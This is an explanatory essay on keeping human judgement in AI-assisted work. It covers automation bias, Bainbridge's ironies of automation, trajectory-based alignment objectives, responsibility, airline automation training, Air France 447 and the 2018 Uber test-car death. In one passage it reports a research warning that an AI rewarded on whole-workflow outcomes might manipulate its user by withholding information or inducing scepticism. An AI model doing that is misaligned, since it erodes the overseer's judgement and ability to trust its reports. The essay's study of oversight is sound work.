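# How human operators keep judgement in the loop of human-AI workflows

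## What keeping human judgement in the loop means, and how it differs from aligning the model

In many jobs, an AI system now drafts, recommends or acts, and a person checks what it has done. For example, a clerk in an insurance office asks an AI system to summarise a customer's claim. She skims the summary, finds nothing odd and approves the claim. But the summary omits the date of the damage, which was after the policy had lapsed, so the insurer pays a claim it did not owe.

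The clerk was there to catch the model's mistake. Keeping human judgement in the loop means arranging the work so that she still forms her own view of the claim and acts on it. That depends partly on the model, but also on how many claims she must clear in a day, when she last read a whole claim file herself, and how her manager reacts when she sends summaries back. Engineers and psychologists were studying this problem in process plants and cockpits decades before language models existed, and much of what they learned applies to the clerk.

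### The people and the loop

The clerk is the operator, the person who works with an AI system or supervises it on a task. (AI companies' own policies often use "operator" to mean the business that deploys the model.) The developer is the organisation that builds and trains the system. The deployer, here the insurer, puts the system to use and sets the operator's duties, time and incentives. The workflow is the people, AI system, steps and rules that together produce the result.

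Human oversight is the part of the workflow in which people monitor, check, stop or overrule the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity intended to reduce risk, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. An approval that never changes an outcome is ineffective by that measure, even if the person giving it is diligent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also rank what oversight can achieve by how demanding it is. The least demanding level is handover, where a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person must notice wrong outputs. The most demanding level is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, and the pair outperforms either the person or the system alone.

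A human is in the loop when the system's output takes no effect until a person acts, as with the clerk's approval. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like someone supervising a car that steers itself. These labels say little about how much the person can contribute. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, therefore sort arrangements by the questions that the machine puts to the person, and count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results. They illustrate the types with a route planner:

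- In trivial monitoring, the planner presents one route and the driver takes it or ignores it. The person can stop the process and do nothing else.
- In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. The machine asks one real question, at the end, and the answer is the result.
- In involved interaction, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and carrying what, and may end up suggesting the train. The exchange has no fixed length.

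Under the usual definition, a clerk whose screen offers only "approve" and "discard" is in the loop, but Chiodo and colleagues would class the clerk as a trivial monitor. They favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to spot trouble early. They concede that after a long exchange it is hard to tell whose contribution produced the result.

Operators can lose judgement through automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction makes what psychologists call an error of commission, and one who overlooks a misspelling because it was not underlined makes an error of omission. The clerk's mistake was an omission, since every statement in the summary was true and nothing in it prompted her to look for a date.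 Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine now does it. It sets in slowly and is hard to see, because a clerk who can no longer assess a claim unaided looks just like one who can until a summary is wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation produces these losses is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, which is mostly about process plants. She wrote that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

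Taking over from automation is hard, and automation deprives operators of the practice they need to do it. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and set the process oscillating. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. The person who steps in also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that an operator taking over needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. She suspected that the automated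 plants of her day concealed the problem, because former manual operators were running them with skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also struggle to monitor automation. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its work. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in general. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her final irony was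 that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's remedies included having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. She advised against raising the failure rate artificially to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied her idea to remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and more automation can each enlarge the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed one example, which was training operators to follow instructions and then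 relying on them to supply the intelligence.

Her argument applies only partly to the insurance office. The clerk isn't controlling a physical process that could start to oscillate, she can usually put a claim aside for an hour, and a model that gets one summary in twenty wrong gives her far more errors to notice than a well-run boiler would. The points about knowledge apply better, because the clerk also learns what a suspicious claim looks like by working through claims, and a colleague who joined after the AI system arrived may never learn it. Fluent text can also make the model's errors hard to see, which is almost the opposite of a system that fails obviously.

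### Scoring an answer and judging a sequence

Technical alignment means making the model itself behave as intended, through training, testing and correction. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, use a few formulas to show what the usual methods leave out. Let x be an input, such as the clerk's request, and y the model's output. A function r(x, y) scores the output by how good people judge it to be. Nobody can observe that function directly. Developers therefore collect ratings, or ask people to choose between pairs of outputs, fit a reward model to these judgements, and train the AI system to

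maximise the expected value of r(x, y)

over many inputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, follows this pattern. The formula is short and assumes a lot. It treats what people want as fixed, whatever happened earlier in the exchange, and it scores each output by itself. The human enters only as a source of labels: r contains no term for what the clerk does with the summary.

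Chen and colleagues replace the single output with a trajectory, the whole sequence of situations, human actions and AI actions. In slightly simplified notation, let xₜ be the situation at step t, hₜ what the person does, aₜ what the AI system does, and "past" everything that happened before. The system should now

maximise the expected value of Σₜ r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; past).

Human actions here include prompting, checking and editing, while AI actions include producing work and expressing uncertainty before continuing. The two objectives can conflict. A programmer may prefer an assistant that answers immediately and sounds confident, and may check its work less and less as a result. An assistant that stops to ask for clarification scores worse at that step but may improve all the later steps. Chen and colleagues say AI-assisted coding should be judged by whether the joint work yields correct, maintainable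 code and preserves appropriate human oversight, not only by whether users accept the generated code.

They also state when a partnership is worth having. Person and system are complementary when

r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; past) > max[ r(xₜ, hₜ, ∅; past), r(xₜ, ∅, aₜ; past) ],

where ∅ marks an absent partner. From the same starting point, the two together must do better than the person alone and better than the AI system alone. Deployers tend to think of the first comparison. The second gets harder to satisfy as models improve, because a reviewer then has to add something to work that is already mostly right.

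A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it concerns workflow design and has nothing to do with alignment. On this view staffing, interfaces and procedures belong to human-factors specialists and organisational designers. Chen and colleagues reply that the boundary is increasingly difficult to maintain, because a model's behaviour can alter what users attend to, when they verify and how they delegate. They add that human-AI teams fail to beat the better of the person and the AI system unless someone has deliberately structured the collaboration. The first point is persuasive. A model that marks the dates it could not find makes the clerk a better reviewer, and whether a model does this reliably depends in part on its training. The second point helps the sceptic at least as much, since structuring a collaboration is largely the deployer's work. The two tasks overlap, then, without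 becoming one. (The influence also runs backwards: where developers train on users' approvals, careless approval can mistrain the next model.)

The trajectory objective remains a proposal. It grew out of a workshop of 70 researchers in September 2025, and Chen and colleagues report no system trained on it. They note that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data, and data on human interaction are expensive. They also warn that a system rewarded for the outcome of the whole workflow might learn to manage its user in ways the user never endorsed, by withholding information or inducing scepticism. They take this risk as a reason for more research, but it is also a reason not to leave the clerk's judgement entirely to the developer. A model that steers her attention well enough to get good results may leave her with very little judgement of her own.

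### What a test of the model can establish

If the outcome depends on the whole workflow, evidence about the model goes only part of the way. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C).

M stands for the model's weights, S for the scaffolding around them (the prompt, memory, tools and user interface), and C for the context (who the users are, what the task is and how oversight works). Their example is two clinical systems built on the same model. System A passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first response. System B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies, and withhold its recommendation until it has them. Both systems have the same weights, so no test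 of the weights can tell them apart.

They distinguish four levels of evidence: the trained model, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over an interaction, and the deployment with its policies and oversight. They find that most benchmarks measure responses to fixed inputs. Two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight properties that matter once a person is using the output. None assessed whether the system helps users check its output, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches its answer.

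In a second test, the researchers ran three models under four sets of instructions to see whether better scaffolding could fill the gap. Coders who did not know which instructions applied rated 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2 for help with checking, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the prompt asked for such help. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all the instructions, and Llama 4 Scout responded weakly and did best as a plain chatbot. Deployers therefore cannot assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

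If behaviour depends on three things, knowing one of them does not settle it, so the formal argument is close to a truism. The practical question is how much the other two change the result, and the evidence on that is thinner. The coders rated whether the transcripts offered help with checking, but the test did not measure whether a clerk who read them would catch more mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of properties comes from research on human-computer interaction and that another tradition would have produced a different audit. They answer the objection that companies already measure their deployed products by arguing that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the deployer's goals, but not whether users can verify what it tells them.

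### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the reviewer can matter. Suppose the insurer's AI system handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. The clerk reviews them all. She catches and corrects a share c of the errors, and she wrongly overturns a share f of the 950 correct answers. The number of errors left is

50(1 − c) + 950f.

| Errors by the AI system | Share caught (c) | Share wrongly overturned (f) | Errors left |
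|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no reviewer | no reviewer | 50 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 59 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 29 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.02 | about 24 |

An attentive clerk who never changes a correct answer to a wrong one leaves 10 errors, and an inattentive one leaves 40. If the insurer buys a better model that makes only 20 errors, the inattentive clerk leaves 16, which is still more than the attentive clerk left with the worse model. To leave only 10, the clerk would have to catch half of the better model's errors.

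Wrong corrections can make review worse than no review. With c at 0.2 and f at 0.02, 59 errors remain, compared with 50 if the insurer had used no reviewer. Review helps only while it removes more errors than it adds, which here means that f must stay below c/19. For the better model, f must stay below c/49, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. In the last two rows, the same clerk, with c at 0.8 and f at 0.02, cuts the worse model's errors from 50 to 29 but raises the better model's from 20 to about 24. Summed over the 1,000 claims, she passes the AI half of Chen and colleagues' test for complementarity with the worse model but not with the better one.

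Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. In those terms, c is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Telling the clerk to be more suspicious is a poor remedy because general suspicion tends to raise both rates. Better information, such as a link from each date in the summary to the page it came from, can raise c without raising f.

The example simplifies in at least two ways. It treats every error as equally serious, although an insurer may mind a wrongful refusal far more than a small overpayment. It also treats c as a fixed trait of the clerk, whereas Bainbridge's argument implies that c will fall as errors become rarer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that c can change within minutes. The study followed people overseeing AI agents on tasks, some of which contained defects that caused no visible failure. When such a task came straight after a visible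 failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Those counts are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. With f at zero, the formula would leave 25 errors at the first rate and about 45 at the second.

The same participants often expressed high confidence after missing a defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct this. A deployer will therefore learn little about c by asking reviewers how carefully they check. Someone has to measure it, for instance with planted errors, which are known mistakes that a tester adds to the work to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures also applies here, because a tester who plants too many errors may teach the clerk to distrust good work, which would raise f.

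### Four kinds of responsibility

When the insurer pays the wrong claim, asking who is responsible can mean four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one. Under one test, something qualifies if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The model's omission, the clerk's approval and a quota that left her forty seconds for each claim could all qualify.

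Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues add criteria for assigning it fairly. The duty should be clear and fit its context, the person should be able to fulfil it with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. If someone must verify every date but has a quota of forty seconds a claim, they can't fulfil the duty in the time allowed, and it conflicts with their duty to meet the quota.

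A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it, could practically have acted otherwise, and were in a position to foresee the consequences. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect.

Legal responsibility, or liability, depends on the law that applies. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

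Causing a bad outcome therefore does not by itself make someone blameworthy or liable. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that an actor can also bear vicarious responsibility for an outcome they did not cause, as employers often do for their employees. An AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it bears no moral or legal responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. Any blame or liability must so fall on people and institutions, and it tends to fall on the person nearest the accident, whom Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

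Chiodo and colleagues want courts to resist that tendency, and they draw an analogy with English asbestos cases. Workers had fallen ill after exposure at several employers, and doctors could not identify whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Developers, deployers and operators might divide liability similarly when nobody can trace an error through a long exchange between person and machine. The analogy is imperfect because a court can count years of exposure but has no comparable unit for how much a model, a quota and a tired reader each contributed to a missed date.

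### What each party can change

Assigning responsibility sensibly requires knowing what each party could have done differently.

| Party | What it can change | What lies mostly outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the model errs; whether it signals doubt, shows its sources and fails visibly; what deployers learn about its known limits | The reviewer's workload, training and authority |
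| Deployer | Whether to use the system for this task at all; the choice of model and scaffolding; time per case; power to overturn; practice without the system; checks on the reviewers | The model's training |
| Operator | How closely to read; whether to form a view before looking at the system's answer; when to escalate or refuse | The model, the interface, the quota |

The operator's row is the shortest in practice. Chiodo and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and others: the overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The clerk can supply the self-control and the intentions, at least until she is exhausted. Her understanding depends on what the developer discloses and what the insurer teaches her, and the insurer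 decides whether she has the power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make this more likely.

Even an excellent clerk can miss that the model is slowly drifting or treating one group of customers worse than another, because the clerk sees claims one at a time and the pattern may show only across thousands. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to the clerk's real-time oversight: a systemic layer, in which developers or designers watch aggregate results and can retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Adding overseers can make it unclear who is responsible. The researchers identified this risk when they applied their framework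 to a hiring process that had two formally designated overseers.

Chiodo and colleagues use the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame as a case. It involved an ordinary alarm system and no AI, but it shows how these shares can be distributed. The alarm sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was unsupervised on his third day in the job. Alarms in France do not call the fire brigade automatically, so he had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to look, and the guard went up into the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer, and more than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade. He could have made that call sooner, but before his shift began, other people had chosen the wording of the alarm, the training, the staffing and the rule about checking first.

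## How airlines train pilots to supervise automation

Airlines spend heavily to keep pilots from facing an emergency the way the employee at Notre-Dame faced his first fire, on his third day and with no supervisor. They train and examine each pilot on a particular type of aircraft, bring the pilot back every year for more training and checks, and put a second pilot in the next seat. Much of the two pilots' work in flight is supervising automation. An autopilot moves the controls, an autothrust system sets the engine power, and a flight management computer follows a route that the crew entered before departure.

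### When the aid is wrong

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people monitor less carefully when a computer is also monitoring. Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. The 80 participants were undergraduates earning course credit, although some later papers call them flight crews.

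Each student flew eight simulated trials of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. The main task was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. The student also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

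| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

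The last row of the table shows that students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid is worth having if it handles more than about four events properly for each one it gets wrong, but this assumes that all events matter equally, which isn't true in a cockpit.

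Students at a desk have little at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights for *Automation Bias* (1998). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine when a false engine-fire message appeared. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" supporting signs that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, those who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

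### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck and its recorders, and the French accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012.

At about two in the morning the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was 32 and had 807 hours on the aircraft type, compared with 4,479 for the pilot monitoring. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his relief.

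At 2:10:05, with the aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that their speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which the computers keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilots now had to fly by hand without reliable speeds, although the aircraft was in level flight and its engines and controls worked. The screens filled with messages about the consequences of the fault, but none identified its cause. The crew needed to make small, measured inputs, hold a suitable nose angle and thrust, and follow the written procedure for unreliable airspeed.

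The pilot flying pulled the nose up and swung the controls from side to side, almost to their limits. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds", but neither man called for the procedure. The monitoring pilot read out the messages in no clear order. He noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend, but didn't name an altitude or a nose angle. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

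After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up. Neither man mentioned the warning, which lasted 54 seconds. The monitoring pilot was trying to get the captain back to the cockpit.

The stall warning was still sounding when the captain came in, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but it stopped within seconds. The aircraft was still stalled and falling at some 10,000 feet a minute, but the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the angle readings that trigger the warning. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. The recordings end at 2:14:28. Nobody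 survived, and the BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

This was the sudden takeover that Bainbridge had described, and the investigators attributed it to more than the two men's failings. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times, and it was indicating nose-up when the stall warning began. The BEA thought the pilot flying probably followed it. In earlier incidents, other crews had treated brief stall warnings as false alarms, so the investigators thought another crew could also fail to react.

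A safety investigation does not assign blame. In the criminal case, which took much longer, a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. The ruling may not stand, because both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). "Solely" is a strong word for a crash with so many contributing causes, but the ruling is compatible with the finding that the pilots' inputs stalled the aircraft, since causing an accident and being responsible for it are separate questions.

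### The skill that fades

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two problems that people often describe together as pilots forgetting how to fly. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

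The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well. They were a little rusty but made few serious errors, even though only 2 of the 16 ever flew with all the aids switched off to stay in practice.

The pilots' thinking skills for hand-flying had deteriorated. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, as all of them had once learned to do. They could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Of the 16 pilots, 7 misidentified the point at which they had to break off the landing, 3 descended below the permitted minimum, and only one completed the exercise without a significant navigational error.

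The researchers also introduced instrument failures with the alerts that normally identify them switched off. When the altimeter failed, every pilot remarked on it, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. In the failure most similar to Air France 447, the researchers blocked the system that feeds the airspeed indicators. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of them set off the warning between 4 and 13 times before they solved the problem.

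About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without aids. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigational errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots maintain their mental skills by following what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but with only 16 pilots, each tested once, they cannot rule out that weaker navigators are more prone to mind-wandering. They also inferred that skills had decayed from what pilots said about their early training, because nobody had tested them then.

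### What airlines do about it

One response is a manual-flying policy, which tells pilots when they may or should switch the automation off. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2022 circular, *Flightpath Management*, recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in normal service as well as in training. The circular is guidance, so airlines may meet its aims in other ways. Eleven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues sometimes turned off the autopilot but left the flight director on, and the researchers judged that following its bars probably does too little to keep instrument scanning sharp. Pilots who follow the bars also do little of the thinking themselves. No manual-flying policy could have prepared the Air France crew, because airline pilots do not normally hand-fly at cruising altitude.

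Airlines also give the second pilot a defined job, which is to monitor the flight path, the instruments and the pilot who is flying. Airlines used to call this person the "pilot not flying" and now mostly say "pilot monitoring". US rules require the pilot monitoring to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. The two pilots coordinate through callouts, which are set phrases for a change of mode, a deviation or a handover of control. A callout lets the other pilot compare what the speaker intends with what the aircraft is doing. On Air France 447, nobody called out the flight director's changes of mode, and when the monitoring pilot briefly took the controls, his colleague took them back without saying anything. The BEA found no set callout for responding to a stall warning in the documentation it examined.

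A second person is not enough without that structure, and may not always be enough with it. In another experiment for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, whose co-pilots had to help monitor while doing arithmetic problems. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Ordering people to verify the aid's advice did not help, nor did adding "Verify" to each message. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. The participants were students with a few minutes' training, so the results don't show that airline crews would do the same, but they suggest that simply adding a second reviewer will achieve little.

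Recurrent simulator training lets crews practise failures they may never meet in service. All three Air France pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator within roughly the previous year. The BEA said the exercise had not helped because trainees more or less knew what was coming, so it did not reproduce the surprise, and because a simple disagreement between instruments was very different from the many messages the crew received on the night. The pilots in Casner's study who said they practised puzzling indications in recurrent training handled the failures no better than the others. The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand through the approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude. US airlines must now train pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed.

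Training departments can only rehearse failures they know about, and they learn of many through incident reports. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so the reports do not go directly to the regulator. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Inspections could not replace these reports, because inspectors see few flights and crews behave well when watched. The BEA calculated that French inspectors saw about one Air France flight in 4,000. But the crash of Air France Flight 447 exposed a weakness in reporting. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had exchanged a great deal of information about iced probes, but they treated the icing as an equipment problem. Crews often described these events too vaguely for anyone to notice that they were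 repeatedly not applying the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The evidence that these practices work is weaker than aviation's reputation suggests. Flying has become far safer over the past half century, but engines, warning systems and air traffic control also improved, and none of the studies cited here compares airlines that adopted a practice with airlines that did not. The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that people keep the specific skills they practise when they practise them under conditions like those in which they will need them.

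### Why other workplaces struggle to copy it

Airline pilots need recent practice to keep their licences. The monitoring pilot on Air France 447, for example, had flown the outward leg to Rio himself because he needed the experience to stay qualified. A claims clerk has no such requirement and could go two years without assessing a claim unaided, probably without anyone noticing.

Pilots also make their most important decisions less often. In the 30 days before the crash, the captain flew 57 hours and made three landings, while an insurance clerk with forty seconds for each claim makes 90 decisions an hour. Two pilots can talk through a landing, but an insurer that assigned two people to every claim and gave them time to discuss it would lose most of the savings from its AI system.

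The captain's file also lists seven training sessions or checks in the year before the accident. Airlines pay for these because regulators require them of every airline. An insurer that takes its clerks off claims for a week to practise without the AI system bears the cost alone and processes fewer claims than its rivals that week.

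## Who answered for the 2018 Uber test-car death

In the autumn of 2017, Uber decided to test its self-driving cars with one person on board instead of two. Uber made this decision itself, whereas US airlines cannot decide for themselves to fly with one pilot. About five months later, on the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

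### The collision

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and camera footage to reconstruct the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road when Herzberg, 49, began pushing her bicycle across it from the left, away from any crosswalk.

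| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
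| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only while it classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

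The system placed Herzberg in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's rules for emergencies then applied. The software treated a hazard as an emergency if avoiding it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during this pause, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the car would brake at its permitted maximum only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would merely soften the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

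Removing the pause alone would have achieved little. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking that started 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at the permitted rate would still have left the car travelling at about 35 mph. The system or the driver had to recognise the danger earlier.

Vasquez was not watching the road. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's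 tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to avoid the crash.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

When Vasquez began her training, every test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel, and the other, the "event tagger", used a laptop to note anything unusual the system did. Uber merged the two jobs after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it told investigators that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two people per car. The NTSB found that Uber's change removed a second observer and gave the remaining driver a task that required looking away from the road. Skitka's student pairs missed as many events as students working alone, which is a reason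 to doubt that a second person would have spotted Herzberg. However, a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for Vasquez to stream a television show for 39 minutes.

A camera filmed Uber's drivers, so the company could have checked on them. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, but had no good estimate of how many. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

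The Volvo also came from the factory with a system that warned of a collision and braked automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But in a similar test by an independent British laboratory, the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly. Uber and Volvo had solved these technical problems by the time testing resumed that December.

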